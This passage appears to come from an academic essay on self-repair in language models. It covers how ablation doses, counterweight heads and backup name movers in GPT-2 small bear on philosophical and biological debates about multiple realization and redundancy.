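A later component that contributes more after an ablation may be responding to a loss that never occurs in normal use, or it may have been counteracting the removed component all along. Ahmad and colleagues argue for the second explanation and believe it accounts for self-repair in general. They tested it by varying a component's signal gradually, because a deletion gives only one point on the response curve.

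### One scale for every replacement value

The scale requires pairs of matched prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one in nearly the same words. Let a be a component's value on the current prompt and a′ its value on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the difference is D = a′ − a. Replacing the component's value with v then gives

dose = 2(m − v)/D.

At a dose of +1 the component keeps its original value. At 0 it has the midpoint value and favours neither answer. At −1 it has the partner's value, so it carries the opposite signal at normal strength.

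Suppose the component's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2 for both prompts, and D is −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 or 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample, drawing 3 | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample, drawing 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

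In this component, a low value indicates a false statement, and zero is lower than either normal value. Zero ablation reverses the signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one, so later layers receive an exaggerated "false" signal on both prompts. This is an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing. Mean ablation removes the signal on both prompts.

In practice, researchers average over the whole dataset, so the mean can miss the midpoint of an individual pair. On the true and false statements that Ahmad and colleagues used, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1 on individual pairs. Resampling gave doses with a variance between 1.35 and 2.48, compared with 1 for a coin flip between +1 and −1. On the name task in GPT-2 small, mean ablation of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 gave a median dose of about 0 for both heads, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40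 percent of the pairs for head 9.6 and on 8 percent for head 9.9.

A large dose doesn't always change a component's value by much. If the values on a pair of prompts are 2.1 and 1.9 and the dataset mean is 1.5, mean ablation gives a dose of −5 on the first prompt but moves the value by only 0.6, whereas a dose of −1 in the earlier example moved it by 2. The dose compares a replacement with the difference between two particular prompts, so it does not measure how unnatural the resulting state is.

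### Measuring a later component's contribution

Ahmad and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each prompt asked whether a statement was true or false. The researchers took true statements from a public collection of facts and paired each with a false one, made by substituting another answer of the same type. They kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly, which left between 478 and 598 per model. They measured the average logit of the right answer's tokens ("True", "true" and so on) minus that of the wrong answer's tokens.

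The researchers worked with units smaller than heads and layers, mostly single MLP neurons. Each unit writes along a fixed direction, which raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. They selected units whose most affected tokens included words about truth or falsity. In each model, one or two of these neurons, which they call the core, carried just over half of the model's total effect on the verdict. They varied the core's dose while measuring the units in later layers.

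To measure a later unit's contribution at a given dose, they replaced its value with the value it took on the partner prompt when the core had the same dose relative to that prompt. The contribution is the resulting fall in the outcome. If the outcome rises, the contribution is negative, which means the unit was pushing the output away from the right answer.

In a toy network, for example, the core's value a is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The core adds a − 2 to the score for "true", and a later neuron adds r = −0.4(a − 2).

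- At dose +1, the core adds 1 on the true statement and the neuron subtracts 0.4, for a score of 0.6. Giving the neuron its value from the false statement, +0.4, raises the score to 1.4. Its contribution is 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8.
- At dose 0, the core is 2 on both prompts and the neuron outputs 0 on both, so its contribution is 0.
- At dose −1, the core is 1 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. The neuron now outputs +0.4 on the true statement and −0.4 on the false one, so its contribution is +0.8.

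The neuron's contribution is always −0.8 times the dose. At dose −1, the core pushes the output towards the wrong answer, and the neuron pushes it towards the right one only because it counteracts the core. The neuron carries no information of its own about the statement, so it could never replace the core.

A unit that also gets information by other routes will contribute something at dose 0. The general equation that Ahmad and colleagues fitted is

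contribution = baseline + slope × dose,

where the baseline is the contribution at dose 0. They call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay, because a relay passes on the core's signal.

In the toy network, zero ablation makes the later neuron output +0.8 on both prompts, which helps on the true statement and does equal harm on the false one. Mean ablation makes it output 0 on both. The choice of constant changes the effect on each prompt but not the average over the pair, and this holds for every constant as long as the later layers respond linearly. So if zero and mean ablation produce different averages on a balanced set of prompts, some response must be nonlinear, perhaps because one of the constants lies far outside the range between the two natural values.

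### Counterweights on true and false statements

Across the four models, 81 of the selected units could respond to the core, and 68 of them had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the remaining 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

The most direct evidence for opposition in the intact model comes from dose +1, where the core kept its original value and the researchers changed only the later unit. Some later units opposed the right answer on both true and false statements. Others had almost no effect in the intact model, as expected of a dormant backup.

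The study features one counterweight from each model. The fitted lines imply the following contributions, averaged over true and false statements:

| Model | Dose +1 (intact) | Dose 0 (signal removed) | Dose −1 (signal reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gemma | −0.94 | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| Qwen | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.01 |

Removing the core's signal weakens the four neurons' opposition to the right answer, but all four still oppose it at dose 0, so none of them replaces the lost signal. If "redundant" means that another part can do the removed part's job, these neurons are not evidence of redundancy. They may not be typical, because the researchers chose them from the units that fitted the line best.

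Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling by the final normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate of 30 percent of a head's direct effect. The type of intervention may explain part of the gap. Ahmad and colleagues reversed a signal, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual vector the way deleting a contribution can.

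The researchers also tested whether the slopes are a property of the network or a product of the experiment. The same units responded in the versions of the models without instruction tuning, and when the researchers disturbed the models in an unrelated way. Using only the weights, they then compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions that each later unit reads. Units that were better aligned with the core had steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This supports the idea that the connection existed before any intervention, but the same is true of every connection in a frozen network. A unit that switched on only after the core was ablated would also need weights that read the core, so the alignment can't show whether a unit was already responding before the ablation. It also doesn't predict whether a slope is positive or negative.

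### How much the straight line proves

All these results come from one task, with the answer read at a single token. The researchers also chose units with a readable vocabulary, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence of how common counterweights are in a model. They acknowledge both limits.

The shape of the response matters more for the argument, because a switch would not produce a straight line. The researchers fitted each line to averages at three doses, +1, 0 and −1, with one slope and separate baselines for true and false statements. They then measured the contributions at +½ and −½, which the fit had not used. The lines predicted those contributions with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range and explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation, depending on the model. The separate baselines were essential for Mistral, where a line with a single baseline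 did worse than guessing each unit's average.

But the new doses lie between the old ones, where many smooth curves would predict the responses well. Relative to the uncertainty of the data, straight segments joining neighbouring measurements had about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve had about a sixth. The curvature is real but small, and allowing for it changed the slopes by less than their standard errors. Predicting responses at doses beyond −1 would be a stricter test, but the line fails it because the responses level off there.

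The fit is also weak near +1, the intact model. When the researchers predicted the intact model's values from the other four doses, they missed by a median of about three standard errors, or 18 percent of a unit's range. Whether a component is dormant depends on what happens just below +1, but the researchers took no measurements between +1 and +½.

Averaging can also hide a switch. Suppose a unit contributes either 0 or 1, and as the dose falls, it switches on at 0.95 on the first of ten prompts, at 0.85 on the second, and so on down to 0.05 on the tenth. Its average contribution then rises by 0.1 for every 0.1 the dose falls, which looks like a steady response even though no single prompt shows one. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over hundreds of prompts.

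The range from −1 to +1 is also less natural than it sounds. The researchers call it "on-manifold" because the core's values there lie between two that occur naturally, but at every dose except +1, those values don't match the rest of the network, which is still processing the original statement. Ordinary prompts may never produce that mismatch.

Ahmad and colleagues say that their results do not altogether rule out switching. A component could still have almost no connection to the core in normal use and become active only under ablation. Finding such a component anywhere would contradict their account.

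### The known backups, head by head

The name task allows a more direct comparison because several groups have measured the same heads. Ahmad and colleagues treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and used 300 pairs of sentences in which the two names swap roles. Ten of the heads they examined, all in layers 10 and 11, could respond. Seven of the ten followed the line, each with a negative slope.

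In their table, they label head 11.6 as a backup name mover and credit the labels to Wang and colleagues, but that head is not among the eight on the original list. The label does have some basis, because Gong and colleagues included the head in the second list of backups that they drew up from the intact network.

Of the eight heads on the original list, 9.0 and 9.7 share a layer with the core and cannot respond to it. Four of the other six followed the line. The next table compares the slopes with the original criterion (a direct effect of more than 2 percent after the knockout) and with measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who removed each head once with the three name movers in place and once without them. A positive effect means that the head contributed to the right answer.

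| Head | Names it copies | Met the 2% criterion | Slope (standard error) | Effect with name movers | Effect without name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Mainly the right one | Yes | Cannot respond | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 9.7 | Lowers the repeated one | Yes | Cannot respond | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 10.1 | Mainly the right one | Yes | −0.004 (0.006) | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 10.2 | Both | Yes | −0.084 (0.006) | 0.05 | 0.31 |
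| 10.6 | Mainly the right one | Yes | −0.012 (0.007) | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 10.10 | Mainly the right one | Yes | −0.018 (0.007) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 11.2 | Mainly the wrong one | Yes | −0.127 (0.010) | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 11.9 | Both | Yes | −0.018 (0.002) | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 11.6 | Not described | No | −0.058 (0.005) | Not measured | Not measured |

Both of the newer procedures show head 11.2 responding most among the listed backups, followed by head 10.2. Head 10.1 hardly responds in either, since its slope is indistinguishable from zero and its effect barely changes when the name movers are removed. The procedures give different results for heads 10.6 and 10.10. Head 10.6 has no significant slope but becomes clearly more useful without the name movers, while head 10.10 has a significant slope but doesn't become more useful.

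This disagreement may not mean much. The slopes of these two heads are 1.7 and 2.4 standard errors from zero, on either side of the threshold for significance. When Ahmad and colleagues ran the analysis with different reference values, all ten heads passed, including 10.1 and 10.6. When they left the intact model out of the fit, two heads stopped passing, and a head in layer 8 that could not have responded began to pass.

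The experiments also differed in which heads they removed and what they put in their place. Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover, 10.0, free to respond, and set the core to its values from a sentence with the names swapped. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed all three name movers and replaced their outputs with those from sentences about three unrelated people. The choice of heads can matter a lot. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed only head 9.9, the effect of head 11.2 changed by 0.01, compared with 0.60 when they removed all three. For head 10.2, the changes were 0.15 and 0.26. The order of the heads is therefore more informative than the sizes of the numbers.

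All eight backup heads met the same criterion, but only heads 10.2 and 11.2 respond strongly under the later procedures. Neither behaves like a name mover, and the four heads that resemble name movers respond weakly or not at all. A head can meet the criterion without responding to the ablation if it already had a moderate effect or if later layers amplified its effect.

Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, has the steepest slope, −0.886, although it is not on the list of backups. Its slope is seven times that of head 11.2 and accounts for about two thirds of the sum of all ten slopes. The six listed backups that could respond account for a fifth. These shares are only a rough guide, because the heads also affect one another, but they fit McDougall and colleagues' finding that the two negative heads supplied 39 percent of the self-repair on this task.

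Ahmad and colleagues found that, across the ten heads, how closely a head's query weights aligned with the core predicted how steep its slope was, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Alignment of the key and value weights did not predict steepness. The name movers' output therefore seems to change where the later heads attend, as it does in copy suppression.

### Standing opposition and dormant backups

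Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup was the release of a connection already active in the intact model. The slopes support this for the heads that respond. But a slope only measures how a head's contribution changes, so the slopes don't show that those heads contributed negatively to the right answer before the ablation.

Four invented heads illustrate the difference:

| Kind of head | Contribution | Dose +1 | Dose +½ | Dose 0 |
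|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the answer | −0.4 × dose | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Dormant, responds in proportion | 0.4 − 0.4 × dose | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Already helping | 0.8 − 0.4 × dose | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Dormant, switches on | max(0, 0.4 − 0.8 × dose) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Every head contributes 0.4 more once the signal is gone, so deleting the signal would show the same compensation for each. The first three have the same slope, and Ahmad and colleagues would call all of them counterweights. Only the contribution at dose +1 distinguishes these three. Head 10.0 is a real example of the third kind. Its slope is −0.055, although it is a name mover and one of the heads that most strongly support the right name.

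"Standing opposition" and "dormant backup" therefore conflict as descriptions of some heads but not of others. In the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, head 10.7 went from −1.25 to 0.27 when the name movers were removed, so more than four fifths of its change came from stopping its opposition. For head 11.2, lost opposition accounted for 0.36 of the 0.60 change and new support for 0.24. Head 10.2 was already helping slightly before the ablation, and nearly all of its later contribution was new. It is the closest to a dormant backup, though its response still follows the line.

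The eight backups as a group also fall between the two descriptions. When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers in four equal steps, the backups' importance grew as evenly as the size of their outputs did. Removing a backup lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.047 in the intact model, and by 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 after the four steps. But on average the backups already helped in the intact model, so as a group they were neither fully dormant nor opposing the answer.

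Ahmad and colleagues' account conflicts only with the claim that a backup switches on. Testing that claim would require weakening the name movers slightly, to doses such as 0.95 and 0.9, and plotting a single head's response on one prompt at a time. A proportional response would begin with the slightest weakening, while a switch would leave the curve flat until some threshold. Averaging over prompts or heads would blur that threshold into a slope.

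Even a bend in the curve would need a further check. The contribution of head 11.10, the second negative name mover, first fell and then rose as Ahmad and colleagues reduced the dose. They suspected this head was responding mostly to head 10.7, which was itself changing. When they set head 10.7 to the same dose as the two name movers, the response of head 11.10 became a straight line almost four times as steep.

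## When two mechanisms count as two realizers of one function

A head that takes over from a removed one may be a second way of doing the same thing, but it may also be a near copy of the first head, or do a different job that happens to push the output in the right direction. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about when one function has several mechanisms, and some of their criteria can be applied to networks.

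### Realization

A mechanism realizes a function in a system if it does what the function requires there. A pendulum realizes timekeeping in one clock, and a quartz crystal does so in another. A function is multiply realized if mechanisms of different kinds perform it.

In *Psychological Predicates* (1967), Putnam used this idea against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. If pain is a particular brain state, then every creature that feels pain must be capable of that state, including the octopus, whose nervous system is very unlike ours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, to refute the theory a critic needs only one mental kind that such different creatures share but realize differently.

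In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) extended the argument to whole sciences. Economics has laws about payments, even though payments by coin, banknote and cheque have nothing interesting in common physically. Fodor thought psychology was similar. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the strongest versions of this view imply that cognitive science cannot and should not look to neuroscience for guidance.

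Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, uses "multiple realizability" for possible cases and "multiple realization" for actual ones. The claim that a trained network contains several realizers is about an actual case, so it needs evidence from that network. It also matters where the realizers are:

| Where the realizers are | Example in brains | Example in networks |
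|---|---|---|
| In different systems | Two people use different areas for the same task | Two separately trained models use different mechanisms |
| In one system at different times | A patient uses another area after a stroke | A backup head takes over in an ablated run |
| In one system at the same time | Two areas are active, and either would be enough | Two heads are active in one run, and either would be enough |

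A dormant backup belongs in the second row rather than the third, which requires overdetermination. The backup gives the network another way to perform the function, but only one of the two mechanisms performs it in the intact network.

### The same function, performed differently

If every physical difference counted, multiple realization would be trivial, since no two brains or attention heads are identical. *The Multiple Realization Book* (Polger and Shapiro, 2016) proposes a stricter test. As Maimon and Hemmo summarise it in *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability*, two realizers must perform the same function, and the difference between them must affect how they perform it. That difference must also be more than the ordinary variation among mechanisms of one kind.

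Shapiro had earlier illustrated the idea with corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull a cork in the same way, so they don't count as different realizers. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with two geared arms do count, because they pull the cork by different means.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small do not clearly pass this test. Four of them work much as the name movers do. Their weights differ, but so far this looks like the difference between corkscrews made of different metals, which work the same way. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 do work differently, but one copies both names and the other copies mainly the wrong name, so it is doubtful that either performs the name movers' function.

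We could describe the function more broadly, as raising the logit difference between the right and wrong names. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 would then count as realizers once the name movers are ablated, but so would any other component that favours the right name. The number of realizers therefore depends partly on how broadly researchers describe the function.

Critics of multiple realization suspect that many supposed cases depend on such choices. Weiskopf disagrees in *The functional unity of special science kinds*. He uses comparisons of early vision in different species to argue that diverse physical mechanisms do converge on common functions, and he maintains that these functions are not groupings invented for the argument.

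### Degeneracy as evidence

Biologists have a related concept, degeneracy, which Edelman and Gally (2001) define in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. For example, different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

One of their examples, which Figdor recounts, is a double gene deletion in fruit flies. Deleting the gene for fasciclin, a protein on the surface of nerve cells, causes no gross abnormality in the developing nervous system, and neither does deleting the gene for the enzyme Abelson tyrosine kinase. Deleting both genes causes major defects, although the two proteins have no obvious similarity in structure or function.

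Figdor argues that neuroscientists already treat multiple realization as an empirical hypothesis, which they call degeneracy. They proposed it to explain results that don't fit the idea that each function has one brain area. In 2002, Price and Friston compared brain scans of healthy people with scans of patients who had damage in the areas that the healthy people used for tasks such as naming pictures. The patients still performed the tasks at normal levels, but their scans showed activity in entirely different areas. Price and Friston concluded that none of the areas active in the healthy people was necessary for the tasks.

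Figdor does not count every case of degeneracy as multiple realization. Duplicates don't count, so a person with two kidneys does not have two realizers of filtering blood. Reading is harder to classify. People can read a word by recognising it and retrieving its meaning, or by turning its letters into sounds. If these are two different functions, each may have only one realizer. A conservative rule would therefore count different structures as multiple realizers only if they carry out the same strategy.

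Figdor thinks this rule may be too strict, and points out that the two reading routes pass Shapiro's test because they have different connections. The four backups that resemble name movers satisfy the conservative rule but do not clearly pass Shapiro's test, while heads 10.2 and 11.2 pass Shapiro's test but do not clearly satisfy the conservative rule.

Bechtel and Mundale (1999) object that philosophers make multiple realization look common by describing mental functions coarsely and brains finely. We can say that people and octopuses share the state of hunger only if we ignore large differences in how they behave when hungry. Bechtel and Mundale argue that if we ignore equally large differences between their brains, the apparent multiple realization disappears. They add that neuroscientists already assume shared mechanisms when they use monkeys to study human brains.

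Figdor replies that researchers treat similarities between species as hypotheses, which sometimes fail when tested. For example, in macaques the visual area V3 is moderately sensitive to motion and its neighbour V3A is not, while in humans it is the other way round. But Figdor also accepts that multiple realization becomes trivial if researchers can match functions at any level of detail with structures at any other. Edelman and Gally are open to this objection because they seem to count two structures as different if their connections differ in even one way.

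### Counting realizers by removing parts

Figdor suggests measuring degeneracy within an individual by its order, which is the number of areas or networks that are each sufficient for the function and have no parts in common. Researchers can find the order by counting how many areas they must damage before performance suffers.

The damage count, the smallest number of parts whose removal stops a system, can differ from the number of non-overlapping sufficient sets the system contains. Suppose a system has five parts that each contribute 1, and it works as long as the total is at least 3. It still works after losing any two parts but stops after losing three, so its damage count is 3. But any two sufficient sets must share a part, because each needs at least three of the five, so the system never contains two non-overlapping sufficient sets. A search for the smallest sufficient circuits could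 still return ten different answers, because there are ten ways to choose three parts out of five.

The damage count also depends on what researchers measure. Some people born without the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, seemed psychologically normal until detailed testing found subtle abnormalities. Similarly, ablating an attention head can leave a network's accuracy unchanged but change its logit difference.

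*Methods matter* describes a case from eye-movement research in which electrical stimulation of either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus makes an animal's eyes jump to a new position. Permanent damage to either area impairs these movements only briefly, but damage to both impairs them lastingly. The stimulation, as in Mueller's proposal to activate components, shows that each area can produce the behaviour, and the damage to both shows that at least one of them is needed for normal performance. Neither result shows what each area contributes in an undamaged animal.

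### Biological results that depend on the method of removal

Biologists have also found that compensation can depend on how they disable a part. *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2015) compared zebrafish with a mutation in *egfl7*, a gene involved in forming blood vessels, to zebrafish in which the gene was intact but blocked.

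| Method | How it works | Blood vessels | Related genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation | Changes the gene itself | No obvious defects | Some become more active |
| Morpholino | Stops cells from making the protein | Severe defects | No such increase |
| CRISPR interference | Stops cells from copying the gene into RNA | Severe defects | No such increase |

The morpholino, a synthetic molecule, might have been toxic. Rossi and colleagues therefore injected it into mutant fish as well, and these fish were less sensitive to it than their normal siblings. Toxicity should have harmed both groups. The researchers also found that some of the genes more active in the mutants could reduce the damage in fish treated with the morpholino, which suggests these genes were compensating in the mutants.

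The trigger for this compensation may not be the missing protein. In the same study, fish with a mutation in the gene *vegfaa* made more RNA from a related gene, *vegfab*. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) reports that blocking the Vegfaa protein caused defects like those of the mutants but did not increase *vegfab* RNA. Later work, reviewed in *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* (2024), links the response to the cell's breakdown of faulty RNA from the mutated gene. The response is also inconsistent, and can appear in older fish but not in younger ones with the same mutation.

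So the cell may be responding to a by-product of the mutation rather than to the loss of the gene's function. Spoofing is a similar side effect of ablation.

Other cases are closer to an active component suppressing its own backup. The mouse protein RPL22 normally suppresses production of a closely related protein, which becomes more abundant and compensates when RPL22 is missing. El-Brolosy and Stainier suggest checking whether the same response appears when researchers only reduce a gene's expression. If it does, the loss of the protein is probably the trigger. Comparing several replacement values for an ablated network component similarly helps identify what triggers compensation.

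In the brain, by contrast, a brief intervention can do more harm than a permanent one. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever in a particular pattern, then injected a drug that temporarily silenced part of the motor cortex. The rats could no longer perform the task. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the researchers then accidentally damaged this area in one rat and decided to destroy it completely. Ten days later, the rat could still press the lever correctly without having practised. Further rats showed the same difference between temporarily silencing the area and destroying it.

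Otchy and colleagues found the same pattern in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing the area Nif ruined the birds' songs, but their singing recovered after permanent damage to Nif. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* attributes the temporary failure to a disturbance in another area that receives signals from Nif. Once that area had adjusted its activity, the birds could sing again.

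Recovery after permanent damage may mean that the damaged area was never directly involved or that another area took over. Bence Ölveczky, who led the study, favoured the first explanation for the rats because they had not practised and so had little chance to learn to use another circuit. He also warned that brief manipulations may show that a circuit can perform a function without showing that it normally does.

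Neither type of intervention is always more reliable. The permanent change in zebrafish hid a gene's normal role, while the temporary one in rats apparently suggested a role the motor cortex did not have.

The comparison with networks is limited because genes and brains can change after damage, while a network's weights stay fixed. Neuropsychologists must assume that a patient still has the same cognitive system after brain damage, which Figdor calls the transparency assumption. This assumption holds for the weights of a frozen network. Ablation is therefore closest to Otchy and colleagues' temporary silencing, which gave later areas no time to adjust. The biological cases are useful as warnings about misleading interventions, but they provide no evidence about how often networks compensate.

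### What an intervention must satisfy

Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives conditions under which an intervention on X shows that X causes Y. Ablations meet some of these conditions better than others.

| Condition | When X is a head's output and Y is the model's answer |
|---|---|
| The intervention changes X | Any replacement that differs from the original output does this |
| It overrides X's usual causes | A constant does this, but added noise does not, because the result still depends on the original output |
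| It affects Y only through X | This holds if X is the head's whole output |
| It is independent of Y's other causes | Resampling meets this, but counterfactual ablation does not, because its replacement still reflects the sentence's wording |

The third condition can fail if X is the information the head carries about the right name. Zeroing the head's output also removes the output's constant part, and resampling may insert a wrong name. So an ablation that intervenes cleanly on a head's output can still be a poor intervention on what the output represents.

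Even a clean intervention does not show that a cause belongs to the mechanism. Stopping a person's heart also stops them reading, but the heart isn't part of the mechanism for reading. Craver (2007), in *Explaining the Brain*, proposes that mutual manipulability is sufficient for a part to belong to a mechanism. This means that changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part.

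This helps with a head that the network needs but whose output is the same on every input. Giving the model a task does not change that output, so the head, like the heart, may be necessary for the task without doing any work specific to it.

A completely dormant backup, which matters only once the main component is gone, is a harder case. By Craver's test, it may be part of the mechanism in the ablated network but not in the intact one.

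Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness*, found a problem in the second half of Craver's test. A whole consists of its parts, so researchers cannot change the behaviour of the whole without also changing at least one part directly. Such interventions are "fat-handed": they change several things at once, which violates Woodward's conditions. Giving a language model a new prompt, for example, changes the activity of many heads and the model's answer together. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest that if researchers persistently fail to change a behaviour without also changing some of a set of parts, the best explanation may be that the behaviour consists of what those parts do.

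Mitchell (2008), in *Exporting Causal Knowledge in Evolutionary and Developmental Biology*, raises a different objection. Interventionists often assume modularity, the idea that researchers can change one part of a system without changing the rules that govern the others. Mitchell argues that robust genetic networks may violate this assumption, because deleting a gene can cause the rest of the network to reorganise. The experiment then shows how the reorganised system works, which may not be how the original worked.

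Frozen networks are modular in this sense because compensation changes the other components' activations but not their rules. The components' effects can still depend on one another. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* describes a common assumption in neuroscience that enough single removals will reveal what each part of a system does. That assumption fails in the name circuit because the heads interact, even though their rules stay fixed.

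### Many circuits and few realizers

The copying circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted show how easily researchers could count too many realizers. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges appeared in all three searches that used tokens of similar frequency. Yet across all five models, circuits performed about equally well on data from another search in the same frequency group. If every difference in connections counted as a new realizer, researchers could add one to the count just by repeating a search on similar data.

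Makou and colleagues also tested whether their methods would notice a real difference in mechanism. They trained ten small transformers on two rules, and the first token of the prompt indicated which rule to use. One rule was to copy an answer from earlier in the prompt, and the other was to recall it from a memorised table. In six of the models, removing a group of attention heads impaired copying but not recall, while removing a group of MLP layers impaired recall but not copying. The researchers then searched these six for circuits.

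In the next table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. To measure transfer, Makou and colleagues added the edges specific to one condition to the edges that all conditions shared. They then divided the average gain in accuracy on the other conditions by the gain on the condition the added edges came from.

| Measure | Common and rare tokens | Two trained rules |
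|---|---|---|
| Overlap between searches in the same condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer to other conditions | 81 to 97% | −6% |

Edges specific to common or rare tokens therefore helped with both kinds of token, while edges specific to one trained rule did not help with the other rule. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal states between prompts with common tokens and prompts with rare ones. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped state at least 94 percent of the time, about as often as when both prompts used tokens of similar frequency.

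However, the control's two rules give different answers, so the models had mechanisms for two different functions rather than two realizers of one function. A closer test would train a model to reach the same answers by two known methods and check whether the search could distinguish them. Transfer tests might miss the difference if the two methods had interchangeable effects.

The copying task also showed a small sign of specialisation. Edges specific to one frequency group improved accuracy by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more on that group than on the others. Makou and colleagues attribute this to resampling, because the advantage nearly vanished under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation. But zero ablation reduced the larger models' accuracy to near chance, which left little room for a difference. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest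 models was bigger, at about 5 to 7 points. The evidence against a weak frequency effect is therefore less clear than the evidence that most of the edges are interchangeable.

These circuits do not pass Polger and Shapiro's test, because nobody has shown that they perform their shared function in relevantly different ways. In the larger models, nearly all the heads that follow the standard copying pattern belong to the core that the circuits share. The edges that differ come disproportionately from heads that have diffuse attention or attend mainly to the start of the text. Many of the circuits may be different selections from one mechanism, like the ten sets of three parts in the earlier example.

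Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why searches might return different circuits. The search may be unstable, one mechanism may have several sufficient subsets, or the model may contain several independent pathways. Their results support the first two, and they say that only targeted removal of several circuits could provide specific evidence for the third.

One of their results is evidence against completely separate pathways. When they corrupted the edges of a single circuit and left all other edges intact, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44 percent for the rest. A second complete copying circuit that shared no edges with the first should have kept working, unless the corrupted signals interfered with it. The circuits may still contain partly separate routes that rejoin at a shared step.

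Researchers can also count too few mechanisms. Makou and colleagues cite evidence from the name task that the same name mover head can carry different internal signals when the wording of the prompt changes, while performing the same broad role. A circuit diagram would show the same head each time and might not show a difference in how the head works.

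## From redundant parts to several overlapping minds: the argument premise by premise

If a network contained two parts that each realized the same function, and that function were enough for a mental state, the network might contain two candidates for a single mind. The argument from ablation results to this conclusion needs six premises. Let A be the removed component or group of components, R the rest of the network, and F the function.

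1. The network still performs F after researchers remove A.
2. So R is enough for F.
3. R was already enough for F in the intact network.
4. A mechanism that includes A is also enough for F.
5. The two mechanisms are distinct realizers of F.
6. F is a mind or a mental state, or is enough for one.

The intact network would then contain several overlapping candidates for one mind. On the name task, A would be the three name movers and R would include the eight backup heads.

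### What survives an ablation

Whether F survives depends on how much loss researchers allow. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the backups, separately and together, the average logit difference fell by different amounts. The last three columns of the table show whether F survives if it requires a logit difference of at least 2.5, 2 or 1.

| Heads removed | Logit difference left | At least 2.5 | At least 2 | At least 1 |
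|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.57 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name movers | 2.29 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Backups | 2.27 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | 1.27 | No | No | Yes |

With a threshold of 2.5, the network needs both the name movers and the backups to perform F. With a threshold of 2, either group is enough, and with a threshold of 1, neither is needed. The argument requires that F survive the removal of either group alone but not of both, which is true only with a threshold of 2.

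A defender could reply that some functions have their own threshold, as naming the right person only requires the right name to rank first. But the model still favours the right name on average after losing all eleven heads, so by that standard the rest of the network can perform the task without either group, and the two groups are not the two realizers.

Even if F clearly survives, R performs it together with the value that replaced A's output. Suppose A outputs 5 plus a signal that is +1 on some inputs and −1 on others, B outputs the signal alone, and a later unit computes max(0, A + B − 4). In the intact network, the later unit outputs 3 when the signal is +1 and 0 when it is −1. If a researcher sets A to its mean of 5, the outputs are 2 and 0, which still distinguish the two kinds of input. If the researcher sets A to 0, the later unit outputs 0 for both kinds, so its output no longer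 distinguishes them.

A constant carries no information about the input, so R alone must be distinguishing inputs after mean ablation. But the network still needs the constant, which comes from A in the intact network. The mechanism that survives mean ablation therefore includes part of A's normal output. Zero ablation removes that part too, but it may put later layers into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. To show that R is enough by itself, researchers would need to show that F survives several different replacements for A's output, including zero.

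### Whether the remainder was already at work

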